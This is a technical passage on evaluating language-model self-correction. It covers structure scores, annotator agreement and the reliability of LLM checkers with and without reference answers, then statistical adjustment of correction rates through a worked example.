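*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the structure of a reasoning trace without checking whether the reasoning is true. A small language model labels each sentence by its role, such as a claim, evidence, a link between the two, or a comment on the reasoning itself ("monitoring"). The score rises when sentences have clear roles and follow one another in approved ways, such as from evidence to claim.

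Across seven models and 39 tests, this score correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.74), so it gives some indication of how well a model is likely to do. Kim and Yang also found it useful as a training signal. But the correlation is with accuracy on whole tests, and a well-organized solution can still be wrong. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average structure score of 0.590 and solved 37%, while Qwen Turbo had a lower score, 0.564, and solved 80%.

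The first line of the hotel answer, "25% of 80 is 25, so a night costs £55", shows why. It moves from evidence to a claim, just as it would with the right numbers. A structure score could even be lower for an answer that expresses doubt about the discount and then corrects it than for one that keeps the mistake. This is because the score gives less credit to sentences that only comment on the reasoning, and it penalizes moves from such comments to expressions of uncertainty.

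Comparing the wording of a critique and a revision has a similar limit. *ReflectEvo* (2025) reports that second answers were more often right when the revised reasoning was more similar to the model's written reflection, which suggests that models did better when they used their critiques. But a critique saying that the discount should be £20 would be about equally similar to the revision that keeps the old tax and to a full repair. The two differ only in whether the tax is £16.50 or £18.

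## How reliable the checkers are, and how to adjust the correction rate

Checkers can misapply even clear rules for judging a revision. Even people who know the subject often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study described earlier, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently score 18 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Judgement | Share of pairs of annotators who agreed |
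|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step contains the first error | 0.434 |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 0.643 |

The annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, but 92.2% of these ratings had the same value, so the main study left the question out. In that study, the physicists and the reviewing language models chose the same step in 51.4% of the solutions where both named one. Random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time.

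A high agreement rate can be mostly due to chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in records of AI agents at work and agreed on 86.8% of the labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.472. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

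Agreement also depends on how hard the errors are to see. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes short traces with simple, unambiguous mistakes. At least three people marked the first mistake in each trace, and their agreement was above 0.98 on a scale similar to kappa. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the critical step in agents' records was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for another with longer records and more code.

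Annotators who judge whether a correction is supported need to agree only on whether the revised argument is sound. If they also judge whether the model found its error, they must agree on which step was wrong. Counts of errors found will therefore be less reliable on hard problems than counts of supported corrections, and a study should publish annotator agreement for each.

### Model checkers with and without the reference answer

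Experts can't read every trace in a large test, so researchers often use language models as checkers. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight of them on all 237 physics solutions. A checker's sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random flagging would score 0.5. Without the reference answer, the results were:

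| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |

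DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity only because it flagged nearly everything.

The same checkers then received the reference answer, with a note that it was correct and a warning that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points, from roughly 65% to 95%. A checker can achieve that by comparing the two final answers without following the argument. A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 across the solutions, higher than any of the eight checkers scored without the reference answer. Yet it would never flag a solution with a right answer, even if the reasoning was flawed.

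With the reference answer, the share of right-answer solutions containing an error that were flagged fell by 8.3 percentage points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for the change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 points, so there is no evidence that the reference answer helped and no firm evidence that it did harm. The sample had only 24 such solutions, and only two of them had load-bearing errors.

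When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with right answers, the checkers were on average not much better than chance at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. This is the result that matters for self-correction, because every corrected answer is a right answer.

Combining several checkers can help. In the *Reasoning Jury* study, Wang and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics solutions whose faulty steps people had marked. When Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it missed 37.5% of the faulty steps. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model, did better than Opus on a score that combines sensitivity and specificity. Pooling verdicts mainly reduced the number of missed errors.

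### The answer-swap experiment

Solutions with right answers also differ in other ways from solutions with wrong answers, so comparing them can't prove that the reference answer itself changed the verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt called correct. They tested seven of the eight checkers this way.

In one condition, the checkers read 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and the prompt gave each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. In the train problem, this would mean telling the checker that 200 km is right. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711) and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a checker that saw no reference answer had located the first error exactly. The checkers passed the solution in 55.4% of these cases when given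 the matching false answer, and in 1.1% when given the true answer.

In the opposite condition, the checkers read 50 sound solutions alongside another model's wrong answer to the same question. The share they flagged as containing an error rose by 0.580 (interval 0.451 to 0.699). In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the checker placed the supposed error at a step before the conclusion, so it faulted sound reasoning.

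Stronger checkers were just as vulnerable. With the matching false answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 19% of flawed solutions, down from 83%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%.

Checks of corrected answers should be answer-blind. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can reasonably treat a trustworthy answer as evidence about a solution, but every corrected answer matches the key by definition. Showing the checker the key therefore doesn't help it identify which corrections rest on faulty working, and gives it a reason to accept all of them.

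The answer key may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely. If a model changes its answer to match a faulty key, the grading program will count the change as a correction, and a checker that sees the key will tend to agree.

Even with the answer removed from the prompt, a checker can infer that the answer is correct if it can tell that it is reading only corrected answers. The evaluator should therefore mix in traces with wrong answers and check the steps separately from grading the answers.

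### Hiding which traces are revisions

The checker's verdict may also depend on whether it is told that a text is a revision. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score that was always below the pass mark of 4.

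The note lowered the average score that seven of the eight models gave to the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. The effect was weakest for code reviews. The experiment did not include step-by-step checks of mathematics. In a smaller test, telling the model to disregard the note did not reduce the shift in scores.

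In a self-correction study, a label such as "second attempt after a wrong answer" could have a similar effect. If only the revisions carry the label, the checker may judge them more strictly than the fresh draws. The evaluator can avoid this by showing the first answer beside the second in both conditions, with the same labels and in random order. Some revisions will still be recognizable from phrases like "the speed was wrong".

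### Adjusting for the checker's errors

Even a good checker misses some flawed traces and flags some sound ones. If its error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the total. Among the right answers in one condition, the flagged traces consist of flawed ones that the checker caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × flawed share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − flawed share)

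Solving for the flawed share gives

true flawed share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers. They estimate the share of correct answers instead of flawed ones, so their sensitivity corresponds to specificity here.

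The denominator measures how informative the checker's verdicts are. For Claude Fable 5 in the physics study it was 0.69, so a change of 2 points in the flagged share would move the estimate by about 3 points. For Qwen3-32B it was 0.056, so the same change would move the estimate by about 36 points, which is too unstable to support any conclusion about corrections.

The formula can also give impossible results. If specificity is 95%, the checker should wrongly flag about 5% of sound traces, so a flagged share of 3% would give a negative estimate of the flawed share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that when a checker flags nothing, its verdicts cannot even put a limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

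Sensitivity, specificity and the flagged share must all refer to the same unit, either single steps or whole traces. A checker that passes 95% of sound steps will pass a trace of ten sound steps only about 60% of the time if its mistakes are independent. Using the 95% step-level figure for whole traces would make many false alarms look like real flaws.

### Measuring sensitivity on the right traces

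The formula covers only traces with right answers, so sensitivity must be the share of flawed traces in that group that the checker flags. A figure that includes traces with wrong answers can be far too high. In the physics study, checkers that had the reference answer flagged 84% of all flawed traces on average, but only about 44% of the flawed traces with right answers.

Suppose 40% of the right answers in a new test have flawed working, and a checker has a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 76% on these answers. It will flag 32% of the right answers. With the correct sensitivity, the formula gives (0.32 + 0.76 − 1) / (0.44 + 0.76 − 1) = 40%. With an incorrect sensitivity of 84%, it gives 0.08 / 0.60, or 13%, which is about a third of the true share.

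The difference is smaller for some checkers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports how often step-scoring models locate the first error in a solution. On problems from the MATH collection, Skywork-PRM-7B located 43.8% of errors overall but 26.6% of those in solutions that reached the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the figures were 68.0% and 68.1%. An experimenter has to measure the difference for the checker in use, because a single discount would be too large for some checkers and too small for others.

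Sensitivity also depends on the kind of error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of error in a trace's calculations. It did not flag a trace in which a model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, but made no calculation errors. The detector flagged 12% of the wrong answers that came from a bad plan carried out correctly, but 18.3% of correct traces. For such errors, the formula's denominator would be negative and the adjustment would be useless.

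The traces used to measure sensitivity should contain the kinds of errors found in real corrected answers, including silent switches and missing derivations. Experts must label the traces using the study's definition of a supported correction. A checker could do well on calculation errors planted in sound solutions, which are easier to produce, and still miss the errors found in real corrected answers.

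Each condition also needs its own measurements of the checker's sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The unadjusted verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Adjusting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33.0 points behind, because the judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate measurements for each model avoided this confident error, but the judge was so poor that the interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

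One model's revisions and fresh answers are probably more alike than answers from two models, but a checker could still judge them differently. For example, a checker may find a revision presented as a correction more persuasive than a fresh solution, even when the correction is incomplete.

### A statistical approach to biased step ratings

The adjustment corrects a total but not the individual verdicts. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) try to correct the verdicts as well. They had GPT-5-mini rate steps from PRM800K, a large collection of mathematics solutions with human ratings for each step. The model was too strict. Its acceptance rate on a test set of 1,000 steps was 7.8 percentage points lower than the human raters' rate.

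The bias grew over the course of a solution. GPT-5-mini was too lenient by 2.7 points in the first fifth of a trace, but in the last fifth it accepted 59.9% of steps, while the human raters accepted 92.1%. This bias could be a serious problem for corrections within a single chain of thought, where the corrected argument comes after the error and often near the end.

The method adds a plain-language summary of the model's bias to the grading instructions, for example that the model accepts 83.1% of steps when the true rate is 91.3%. The model then rates new steps using these instructions. After one round, the gap on the test set fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%.

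These gains came almost entirely from making the model less strict. Since 91.6% of the test steps were sound, calling every step sound would have been even more accurate, though it would have caught no errors. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a difference within noise. The checker was hardly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, so an experimenter who uses the method still has to measure the new sensitivity and specificity and apply the adjustment.

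The paper also uses a statistical technique called Design-based Supervised Learning, which may be more useful for correction rates. Experts label a random sample of steps, and a statistical model learns from these labels to predict the experts' verdict on every step. For each labelled step, the prediction comes from a version of the model trained on other problems, so comparing it with the expert's label gives a fair measure of its error. The technique then uses these errors to correct the overall estimates. If the experts label one step in ten, each error counts ten times, because each labelled step also represents nine unlabelled ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used this technique to estimate how features such as a step's type and position relate to its soundness. With 200 expert labels, the average error of these estimates was 0.84, compared with 6.09 when using the labels alone. The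 advantage had disappeared by about 1,200 labels.

A correction study could do the same with whole traces, using a random sample of right answers from each condition. The sample would contain each kind of flaw roughly as often as it occurs, so the experimenter would not have to assume that the checker is equally sensitive everywhere. Any bias the experts share would remain, because the method treats their labels as the truth.

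### A worked evaluation

Suppose a model gets 400 questions wrong at first. It revises each answer after writing a critique and, as a control, makes one fresh draw for each question. Revision produces 100 right answers and the fresh draws produce 60. An answer-blind checker, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 in both conditions, examines the working behind all 160 right answers.

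| | Revision | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by the checker | 30 | 21 |
| Flagged share | 30% | 35% |
| Estimated flawed share | 38.5% | 46.2% |
| Estimated sound answers | 61.5 | 32.3 |
| Sound answers as a share of the 400 errors | 15.4% | 8.1% |

For revision, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.65, or 38.5%. That leaves 61.5 of the 100 right answers with sound working. For the fresh draws, it gives 0.30 / 0.65, or 46.2%, which leaves 32.3 of 60.

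The raw correction rate is 100/400, or 25%. Subtracting the fresh draws' 15% leaves 10%. With the step checks and the adjustment, revision produced 29.2 more sound answers than the fresh draws did, equal to 7.3% of the 400 original errors.

The fresh draws need the step check too, because some of their right answers come from flawed working. Subtracting all 60 right answers from the 61.5 sound revisions would leave an excess of only 0.4%, and revision would appear almost useless. If both conditions had the same flawed share, 38.5%, the excess would be 6.2%. The error could also go the other way if revision produced more silent switches than fresh attempts did.

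### What the 7.3% describes

The excess compares two conditions and, like any comparison with fresh draws, does not identify 29 particular answers as real corrections.

The checker's verdict isn't conclusive for individual answers either. Its error rates imply that, among the 100 revised answers, about 27 of the 30 flagged traces are flawed, as are about 11 or 12 of the 70 that passed. A corrected answer that passed the check therefore has roughly a one-in-six chance of having faulty working.

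Counting the errors that the model found requires a separate comparison of each first trace with its revision, because the excess does not measure that number either.

### Uncertainty

The 7.3% estimate depends on which 400 questions were in the test. If the results of the two conditions were independent, this sampling variation alone would give a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 12.8%. Some questions are easier than others under both conditions, which usually makes the interval narrower.

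Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose the experimenter measured sensitivity on only 24 flawed right-answer traces, the number in the physics study, and the checker flagged 17 of them. The true sensitivity could then plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 85%. Over this range, the estimated number of sound revisions runs from 46 to 69. The excess changes less, from 6.2% to 7.8%, because an error in the sensitivity estimate shifts the results for both conditions in the same direction.

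That protection disappears if the checker's sensitivity differs between the conditions. If it catches 70% of flawed fresh draws but only 50% of flawed revisions, the true number of sound revisions is 44.4 and the excess is 3.0%. If it catches fewer than about 42% of flawed revisions, the fresh draws produced more sound answers than the revisions did. An interval that assumes equal sensitivity does not include this uncertainty.

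The bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data, is a practical way to combine the known sources of uncertainty. Each resample should keep a question's revision and fresh draw together, as Fiedler recommends for paired comparisons. It should also draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often pairs of reviewers raise similar points about a paper. Multiple attempts at the same question must also stay together. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that accounting for the similarity between steps from the same problem made standard errors 3 to 3.5 times larger.

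With only 160 right answers, it would be better to have experts read them all. Lee and colleagues compare a model checker with human labelling when both use the same number of human labels. Their formula implies that a checker with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% before its adjusted verdicts can give the more precise estimate. The checker in this example falls slightly short of the corresponding requirement for its two rates. A model checker is more useful when there are thousands of corrections and experts can label only a sample.

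### Right answers that revision spoils

The 7.3% covers only questions the model first got wrong, so it has to appear beside the number of right answers that became wrong. Suppose the 400 errors came from a test of 1,000 questions, and the model also revised its 600 right answers. If it made 45 of them wrong, accuracy would rise by 5.5 points, from 60% to 65.5%. If it made 120 of them wrong, accuracy would fall by 2 points, even though the excess of sound corrections would still be 7.3%.

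Fresh draws are a useful control here too. If they correct 60 answers, they should also spoil about 60. A revision method that spoils 45 is therefore better at keeping right answers than a fresh draw, while one that spoils 120 is much worse. The number of spoiled answers doesn't need adjusting for the checker's errors, because the answer key alone shows when a right answer has become wrong.
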